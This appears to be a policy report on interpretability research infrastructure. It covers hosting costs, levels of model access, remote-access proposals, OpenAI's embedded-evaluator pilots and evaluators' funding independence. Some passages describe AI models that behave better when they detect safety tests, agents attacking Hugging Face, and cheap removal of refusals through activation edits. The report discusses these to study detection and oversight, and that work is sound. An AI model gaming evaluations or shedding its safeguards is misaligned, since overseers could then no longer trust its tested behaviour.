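Copying the code is only a small part of replicating a shared inference service. Anyone taking over from NDIF would need about $210,000 a year to rent its H200 node, as well as engineers and permission to host the models. The Ansbach group showed that a copy is possible, though with smaller models and only 16 pilot users.

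ROOST's experience with its moderation console shows that a move can take months even when the owner cooperates. In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology of Cove, a startup that ran the console as a hosted service. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), "acquiring the code was the easy part", because other organizations couldn't run it on their own machines. ROOST rebuilt the console, renamed it Coop, and released a first version in February 2026. One large user has since told ROOST that running its own copy of Coop cut its safety team's costs by about 95%.

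During a similar seven-month move, keeping the H200 node running would cost NDIF's users about $120,000 in rent. A reserve could cover this, which makes a reserve more valuable for a service than for a library. It would also help if the operator regularly tested whether an outsider could install the service from its public instructions.

### Order and income

Surtani argues that a project with one maintainer and sudden popularity is in the riskiest position in open source, and that a neutral home makes it easier to recruit others. He says rules are easy to agree on early and cause fights when a foundation imposes them later. He is the AAIF's technology chief and wants projects to join, but the history of TransformerLens supports part of his case. Its handover from Bryce Meyer to Jonah Larson depended on the two knowing each other. A foundation could have kept a list of possible successors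 and held the passwords.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives no funding to projects in Sandbox, and its *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* warns that after acceptance, "the project team keeps doing the work." Accepted projects can get extras such as free automated testing on GitHub. These would help a library that has to be tested on many models, but they wouldn't pay its maintainer.

Some foundations do pay for software development. The PHP Foundation supports PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *The PHP Foundation Impact and Transparency Report 2025* (Barron, 2026) states that the foundation had 536 sponsors and individual contributors that year and wrote about 42% of the changes to the language's core. The foundation's organizers gave companies a simple way to pay for software they already relied on. Fewer companies rely on interpretability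 software, so a new foundation for it would probably have to start with philanthropic money, as ROOST partly did.

The case for a foundation is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest, but a shared host could still help small grants cover more. On the figures above, TransformerLens and Neuronpedia would together have had a budget of about $350,000, enough to meet Educopia's minimum. A 10% fee would be $35,000 a year. For that they could share an accountant, a closure plan and a policy on code written by AI, which each would otherwise have to arrange alone. Wasser reports that pyOpenSci is already preparing guidance on such policies for maintainers, and the guidance will be free to adapt.

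## Access to models: what outsiders can study and on whose terms

A well-funded host could keep TransformerLens and Neuronpedia running for years, but it couldn't give their users access to the internals of a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. With another $100 million, NDIF could buy more GPUs and load larger open-weight models. Its users still couldn't read activations from the strongest models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

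### Five levels of access

| Level | What a researcher can do | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Test behavior and look for failures | ChatGPT in a browser |
| Token probabilities | Measure how likely the model finds any chosen word | The original GPT-3; some current services, in part |
| Activations through an interface | Probe, patch and steer the model while it runs | NDIF, for open models |
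| Weights | Train SAEs, retrain the model, keep a fixed copy | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Trace behavior to training examples and watch it develop | Pythia, Olmo, SmolLM |

Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saves at intervals during training.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model recognizes safety tests and behaves better during them. A researcher who can see only the model's text can compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary tasks. The researcher can also ask whether the model noticed a difference, but its answer might not reveal this. Access to token probabilities also lets the researcher end a prompt with "The user in this conversation is" and compare how likely "real" and "fictional" are as the next word. This can detect a suspicion too weak to change the model's most likely answer.

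Researchers with access to activations can test the mechanism directly. They train a linear probe to distinguish tests from ordinary tasks, shift the activations in the direction the probe finds, and check whether the model's behavior changes.

An interface is less convenient for training SAEs. Google trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 4 billion tokens, and storing the activations for that many tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 65 terabytes. A remote user would need the host's permission to train on its machines, while someone with the weights needs only the hardware. A researcher who also has the training data and checkpoints can look for the examples that taught the model to recognize a test and find out when it learned to do so.

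Companies sometimes give chosen testers more access than customers get. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning (METR, 2026). METR's list of what it received doesn't include activations. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the evaluation.

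### How open a model has to be for science

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models are unsuitable for most research into how language models behave and why. One reason is that companies change their products without renaming them. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison on them.

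Outsiders also can't study a closed model separately from the product around it, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search. If a new release is better at arithmetic, they can't tell whether the model improved or the company gave it a calculator.

Finally, text reveals little of what a model computes. Michaelov and colleagues use a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To find out whether a model grasps that leaves would work and water wouldn't, a researcher checks whether

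p(leaves | story) > p(water | story).

The model's top choice may be neither word, and then its text doesn't show which of the two it ranks higher. Asking the model directly which is more sensible is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions.

Closed models have some uses in research, according to the paper. Researchers can use them to show that some system can do a task, or to produce answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. Researchers who study how AI affects people, including its possible harms, should also generally study the products people use. Closed models are never enough for research on internal mechanisms, and open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing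 these problems.

They also discuss the main objection, that the most advanced abilities may exist only in closed models. They reply that a claim of superior performance needs the same safeguards as any other comparison, so a company's reported scores aren't a good enough reason to choose its model. This is persuasive for a linguist studying grammar, but less so for safety research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and a researcher who wants to know why can't learn much from an open model that has never done anything similar. That is a reason to seek access to the closed model's internals, but it doesn't make experiments on the text it produces any more reliable.

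### How well open models stand in for closed ones

The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders at its release in spring 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes a similar gap in hacking ability. In September an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because DeepSeek has reason to understate it and the committees have reason to overstate the threat.

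Users of free tools are even further behind, though more funding could close this part of the gap. The two largest models that NDIF listed in mid-2026, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, came out in July 2024 and January 2025. Even at 8-bit precision, a trillion-parameter model would take up 1,000 of the 1,130 gigabytes on NDIF's biggest node, leaving little room for experiments.

It is harder to know whether findings from an open model hold for a closed one with similar abilities. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values, and reported that just 1 to 5% of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs across the models. Knowing what one model's neurons respond to may therefore be of little use for understanding another's.

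Broader findings seem to last better. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues, tracked Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. The models kept using the same overall procedure for simple tasks, even when different attention heads took over parts of it. Both studies used small models, so neither shows what would carry over to a frontier model.

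The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and replicate their abilities. Training on those outputs could make Chinese models answer like American ones without making them compute the answers in the same way. Anthropic could check by running the same experiments on Claude and on an open model, but outsiders can run them only on the open model.

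### Whether Chinese companies will keep supplying weights

Alibaba and DeepSeek made 13 of the 40 models listed on Neuronpedia's home page. Outside researchers' access to the best open-weight models therefore depends partly on decisions by the US and Chinese governments.

The Republican chairs of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on November 20, 2026. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. The chairs' investigation covered commercial users, including Airbnb and DoorDash, and did not focus on interpretability research.

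The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want companies to list the AI models in their products and the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

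A ban on federal contract work probably wouldn't stop NDIF from hosting DeepSeek R1, because NDIF has a research award rather than a procurement contract. NSF could still adopt a similar rule for its awards, or a cautious university could remove Chinese models before being required to. The committees have a reason to exempt research. They warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and examining activations is one way to look for such differences.

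Chinese developers could also stop releasing their models openly. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, though this matters less to a university. The committee also describes leading Chinese developers as losing large sums despite state support, so free releases depend on their backers' willingness to keep funding them. If Chinese releases stopped today and nobody replaced them, a six-month gap would grow to 18 months after a year.

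The committees want an American open-weight program to compete with the Chinese models. A bill to promote American open models was already moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Cheap American models would also help researchers, provided their developers published the weights on terms that let people modify and share them.

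### Models with open training data

Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, Olmo and SmolLM as the most open models available. Each comes with weights, training data, training code and checkpoints. Their developers have quite different funding sources.

EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia, has relied on grants and donations, some of them from AI companies. Hugging Face pays for SmolLM itself. Ai2, which makes Olmo, has the largest publicly announced award of the three. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2 project that builds open models for science. The total is about 17 times NDIF's award. NSF also funds NDIF, and Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these models run.

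These models are much smaller than the leading Chinese ones. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and Olmo 3's has 32 billion, compared with about 670 billion for DeepSeek R1. Researchers often have to choose between a more capable model and one with a public record of its training. Pythia is several years old but still useful for studying how abilities develop, because its checkpoints let researchers examine the model at any stage of training.

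### Remote access to closed models

In a 2024 memo, NDIF director David Bau suggests that AI companies offer researchers the kind of access to closed models that NNsight gives to open ones. The company, or a host it trusts, would keep the weights. Researchers would submit experiments and get back only the results.

Remote hosting would give the developer control that it loses when it publishes weights. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image model that people used to make sexual images of children. Its developer, Stability AI, couldn't recall the copies. A remote host could suspend an abusive user or update the model for everyone.

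An obvious worry is that users could steal the weights a piece at a time. Bau replies that contracts can forbid this and that limits on outgoing data can make it slow enough to detect. For a model of size S and a total download limit of B per day, copying the weights takes at least

S / B days.

A trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If a host limited downloads to 5 gigabytes a day across all users, copying the model would take 400 days, and nobody could download anything else during that time. A day's allowance would cover about 300,000 linear probes for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, but activations from all its layers for only about 3,800 tokens. Researchers could stay within the limit by doing most of their analysis on the host's machines.

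The limit does little against a rival who wants the model's abilities rather than its exact weights. A gigabyte holds more than 100 million words of text, and the fraudulent accounts that the House committees describe collected only outputs. Activations could also reveal design secrets, such as how many layers a model has. The host could admit only vetted researchers, but this would exclude some of the independent researchers who most need public tools.

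Another risk of interventions is that a user who can change activations may be able to turn off a model's refusals. People can already do this to open models, and the House committees put the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. With a remote model, the host could at least record what each user did and block dangerous experiments.

Each neutral host that Bau suggests would give thieves another place to steal the weights, so a company may reasonably refuse to send its best model to a university. An interface on the company's own servers would avoid that added risk, but the company could then see every experiment.

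A pilot between Google and AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, addresses that last problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for a particular test. A remote interpretability service would need to hide researchers' interventions as well as their prompts.

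So far the proposal has had little effect on closed models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that gives users access to a closed model's internal states. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits, but those audits will check compliance and don't entitle the public to an interface.

### What OpenAI and Transluce agreed

In September 2026 AI companies offered a different kind of access, for a few people at a time. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November OpenAI announced the first agreements, with four organizations, but they are narrower than Altman's promise.

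Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published detailed terms for its work at OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December. They will assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly).

Transluce can use a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. It can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models and ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can tell the public what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

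OpenAI won't pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These controls protect trade secrets, but they also give OpenAI a say in who assesses it.

Transluce controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions significantly weaken the evidence or the conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly, though readers won't be able to judge the missing evidence.

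The agreement also forbids publishing results on internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in a newer internal one, the public would learn only about the released model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

Transluce first raises disputes about access, redactions or other terms with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the same committee, or take a concern directly to the committee if that fails. No outside body can overrule the company.

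Transluce acknowledges that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. It regards the six weeks as a first step, and both sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

### Limits on the other assessors

Apollo Research has more time but has already complained about its access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz reports.

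Apollo's staff also need OpenAI's involvement to have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement and the access Apollo received, but Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access at least lets the dispute happen in public.

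OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Evaluators have proposed some. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published minimum conditions for outside evaluations in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, more than 200 people signed the forum's September 2026 letter on embedding evaluators. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the conditions or the letter.

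### What users of public tools get

Embedded assessors can study things that no one can learn from an open model, such as how a company tests its models before release and whether it responds to bad results. METR, for example, will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is access that outsiders can't buy.

Little of this access is for interpretability. Transluce's published terms cover models, written reasoning, transcripts and documents, but don't mention activations. Goodfire will analyze model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The published terms don't provide an interface for researchers elsewhere or commit OpenAI to releasing weights or SAEs for the models under study.

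Results from inside OpenAI will also be hard to check. If Transluce reports a flaw in one of OpenAI's private tests, other researchers will depend on OpenAI for access to the same transcripts and model versions.

The assessors could still help users of public tools by publishing methods that also work on open models. For instance, a better way to detect deception in written reasoning could become a free program that anyone can run on Qwen or Olmo. Users could then test the method on those models, but they would have to rely on the assessors to tell them whether it works on OpenAI's.

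## Whether funding ties compromise independence

Readers who can't check an assessor's findings on a closed model have to decide whether to trust the assessor, so they have reason to ask who pays for the work. The same question applies to open tools such as Neuronpedia, which lists Anthropic as a supporter and once got some of its funding from an OpenAI program.

A funder can influence findings, for example if an evaluator softens a report to keep a donor. It can also influence which questions researchers study and which tools get built, without changing any results. Taking its money can also reduce public trust in a project, even if the work is sound. How much each of these effects matters depends on how easily outsiders can check the work.

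### From open code to confidential reports

If Anthropic paid the whole salary of TransformerLens' maintainer, it would have little chance of making the library give false results, because anyone can read the code and compare its outputs with the original model's. People don't always check, and a fault that left parts of the library in training mode remained until work with a coding agent exposed it. A sponsor could more easily influence what gets worked on, for instance if the maintainer supported the sponsor's models first. Users would notice that other models weren't supported, and any of them could write the missing adapter.

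Published SAEs are harder to check. Goodfire told users that it had removed features from its Llama SAEs before publishing them. If Goodfire had not told them, users would probably have had to train their own SAEs to find out what was missing.

Independence is harder to establish when a benchmark has to stay secret. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's support until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch later conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but some mathematicians wrote them without knowing that OpenAI was funding the work.

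Readers can check the least when an outside group assesses a company's unreleased models or internal practices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe which important evidence it had to leave out. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

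METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic had power over the October report because it controlled the information, so a strict funding policy would not have removed that power.

| What the money supports | How outsiders can check the work | Main risk from a funder |
|---|---|---|
| Code library | Read the code and rerun the analysis | A skewed agenda |
| Published SAEs | Train another SAE, at some cost | A skewed agenda and undisclosed omissions |
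| Secret benchmark | Rely largely on what its keeper discloses | Doubtful scores and lost trust |
| Assessment of a closed model | Read what remains after redaction | Softened findings and lost trust |

### Where Transluce gets its money

Transluce, one of the four groups OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments, publishes unusually exact figures on its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and neither company itself gave any money.

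The combined 38% may understate how much of Transluce's income comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the figure would leave out an outside investor, or someone who had quit Anthropic a month earlier and still held a large stake in it.

The pressure from such donations depends on their size and on how donors would react to criticism. If they supply a share s of revenue, and a harsh report raises the chance that they stop giving by Δp, the expected loss is

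s × Δp

of a year's revenue. With Δp at 10 percentage points, a harsh report on Anthropic would cost Transluce an expected 3.2% of its revenue, and one on OpenAI 0.6%. The true value of Δp could be zero or even negative, since some employees may give because they want tougher scrutiny of their employer. The number of donors matters too. Fifty people who each supply 0.64% have far less power than one who supplies 32%, but Transluce's policy doesn't give the number.

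In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce's larger funding tie is to OpenAI's rival, Anthropic. Anthropic employees supplied more than five times as much of Transluce's revenue as OpenAI employees did, and those who own Anthropic shares could gain if a report damaged OpenAI. OpenAI could easily cite this tie to dismiss a critical report, even if the report were accurate.

Transluce's rules deal with some of these problems. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits. It will label any paid evaluation as paid and require the developer to do the same, although it had carried out none by November 2026. When it publishes findings on a system, it discloses whether it has received money or free computing from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

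Transluce requires staff, board members and some contractors to report possible conflicts of interest before they carry out or oversee an evaluation. At a minimum, it excludes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. The policy doesn't define "significant". Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

These rules would stop an employee with a large holding of Anthropic shares from evaluating Claude, but a donor with the same holding could still pay that employee's colleagues. The rules also don't cap donations from AI company staff, so their share could rise from 38% to 80% without breaking the policy, provided Transluce disclosed it. Still, the disclosure lets critics debate a specific figure.

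### What other groups accept

METR is stricter about donations and won't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies or money given at their direction. Elizabeth Barnes had earlier described METR, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, as open to gifts from lab employees if it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR still gets significant free access to companies' models, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations.

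FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, sells consulting to model developers. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or charities acting for them, at 10% of annual revenue. Employees' personal donations don't appear to count towards the cap. FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical, so that donations don't subsidize companies. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but not ones that would endanger its freedom to comment on public models.

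Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in itemized gifts. Epoch also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what they paid. It insists on full editorial independence over work it can publish, and now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. Unlike Transluce, Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in an industry it analyzes. Epoch argues that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

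The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, accepts corporate funding by design. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that its main corporate funding must be unrestricted, so a company can't pay for a particular project. The board has equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, so neither group has a majority, and directors don't decide the results of individual projects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) accepts money from individual donors but refuses all money from for-profit organizations.

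| Group | Payment from an AI company | Gift from an AI company's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed, with disclosure of the total share |
| METR | Has accepted none | Refused |
| FAR.AI | Allowed, up to 10% of revenue | Apparently outside the cap |
| Epoch AI | Allowed for contract work | Accepts individual gifts |
| Partnership on AI | Allowed as unrestricted support | Not addressed |
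| IAPS | Refused | Allowed unless it could compromise independence |

A rule against company money therefore does little to protect independence unless it also addresses money from the company's staff and shareholders. This gap will matter more as Anthropic's founders give away the shares they have pledged.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to set common rules for outside evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. METR staff also contributed, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The rules therefore come largely from groups that will use them to vouch for their own work.

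AEF-1, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, requires that evaluators have enough access to test a system properly. They must at least be able to submit their own queries, and ideally they also have access to the system's internals. They also need adequate computing and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator's organization or finances. Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts that bear on the evaluation. They can use a checklist to report how well each evaluation met these requirements.

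The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report, though the letter doesn't specify who would provide that funding.

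### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behavior, thinks these arrangements make evaluators look more independent than they are. In late November, he mapped the ties among AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

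METR refuses gifts from AI company employees, but not from outside investors in those companies. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The fund has also supported Neuronpedia.

Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would react if charities linked to BP and Shell funded those companies' inspectors. He anticipates the objections that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the problem lies in the structure, whatever the people in it intend, so evaluators can't resolve it by showing that their staff are honest.

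Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently did or hope to. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current work. A coauthor of a Transluce report on tests of GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's safety documentation. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

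AEF-1 also lets a company's competitor control an evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses the competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in 2025. It isn't public whether Anthropic still has that stake or any control over Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A doctor with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

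To show how the remaining gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts a group that evaluates the company. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the group through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job, and he worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and future invitations. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. Readers would find it especially hard to take the donor's stake into account, because the standard doesn't require anyone to disclose it.

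### How the evaluators could answer

Bak-Coleman describes only one response, in which people involved with the forum pointed him to AEF-1, which he then criticized in his second essay. A fuller defense has to be reconstructed from the groups' published policies and conduct, and is not a statement by any of them.

The case that funding ties do not compromise independence would start with disclosure. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and Transluce published the figures on its donors. AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions, and METR's ban on employee donations shows that members can do more. METR also has a broad range of other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute.

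A second argument is that if evaluators excluded everyone with ties to AI companies, those companies might face fewer and less capable critics. Experts on frontier models have often worked at AI companies, and much of the money for AI safety comes from people who have invested in them. Finally, the hope of future access hasn't kept every evaluator quiet. Apollo Research complained publicly about OpenAI in December, only weeks into its pilot.

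This defense works better for staff than for donors. Disclosure and recusal are ordinary ways to handle an employee's conflict, and the forum could extend its checklist to recent and prospective jobs by adding a few questions. Donors' conflicts are harder to handle because a group can't give up a third of its budget. It can limit how much of its funding comes from people tied to any one company, as FAR.AI does with its consulting income, and ask large donors to disclose their stakes.

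The prospect of future access may influence evaluators more than money does. Suppose half of an evaluator's work depends on access to one company, and a harsh report cuts the chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%. The expected loss is 15% of its work, nearly five times the 3.2% of revenue in the earlier example. Both figures are invented, but they illustrate why an evaluator that takes no industry money can still have reason to soften its criticism. Apollo's complaint is evidence against this worry in one case, but readers don't hear about complaints that evaluators decide not to make.

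### What happened in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship far more thoroughly in medicine. Bak-Coleman links to a review for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, in which Lundh and colleagues (2017) examined *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. They combined evidence from 75 papers, each of which had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They reported the differences as risk ratios:

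RR = share of sponsored studies with an outcome / share of other studies with it.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that match the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

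If half of the other studies reached a favorable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 means that 67% of the sponsored ones did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether the two groups differ.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the pattern. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). A sponsor can still get a flattering result from a well-run trial, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also choose to sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap. The review compared existing studies, so it can't separate that choice from the influence of money.

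The closest parallel in AI to a sponsored medical study is a company paying for a study of its own model. Transluce is further from that case because its donors are individuals, its gifts are unrestricted, and it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. The 34% figure from medicine therefore shouldn't be applied to its reports on Anthropic. But the medical evidence does suggest that studies can pass the usual quality checks and still favor a sponsor, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a checklist such as AEF-1.

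The evidence applies even less directly to a software library, which contains no conclusions about anyone's product. It is more relevant when a tool's maker reports how well the tool works. Outsiders with the right hardware can test Neuronpedia's claims about its engine's speed, but Goodfire's claim to have halved hallucinations is harder to check without access to the same model and methods.

### Influence over what gets built

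Unrestricted gifts protect findings from donor influence better than they protect the research agenda. Donors who attach no conditions still choose one group over another, usually because they like its plans. Epoch AI can publish what it wants with Coefficient's money, but an organization whose plans Coefficient disliked might never have grown large enough to publish much.

The greater danger with interpretability tools is that the companies providing them influence which models researchers study. Google's free SAEs draw researchers towards Gemma without influencing their results, which can still embarrass Google.

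Some proposals would let companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they select. It calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its plan on the TÜV, German inspection bodies that grew out of efforts to prevent steam boiler explosions. A clearinghouse would make it harder for one company to punish a critic by withholding money. But companies would have more reason to try to influence the clearinghouse, and they could still limit what evaluators see unless a law required access.

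Evaluators also borrow resources other than money. Adan and colleagues used documents published between 2022 and 2025 to study who designed twelve African AI evaluation projects and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind them. Groups that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. The sample is small and includes only well-documented projects, but the researchers found a similar division of labor in three international testing exercises, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

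Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the duration of the grant, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. They count a company's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, an evaluator that studies Olmo with TransformerLens on grant-funded machines is in a strong position, even if some of the grant came from an Anthropic shareholder. It can choose its own questions, repeat the experiment and publish everything. Readers can also download the same model and run the same code.
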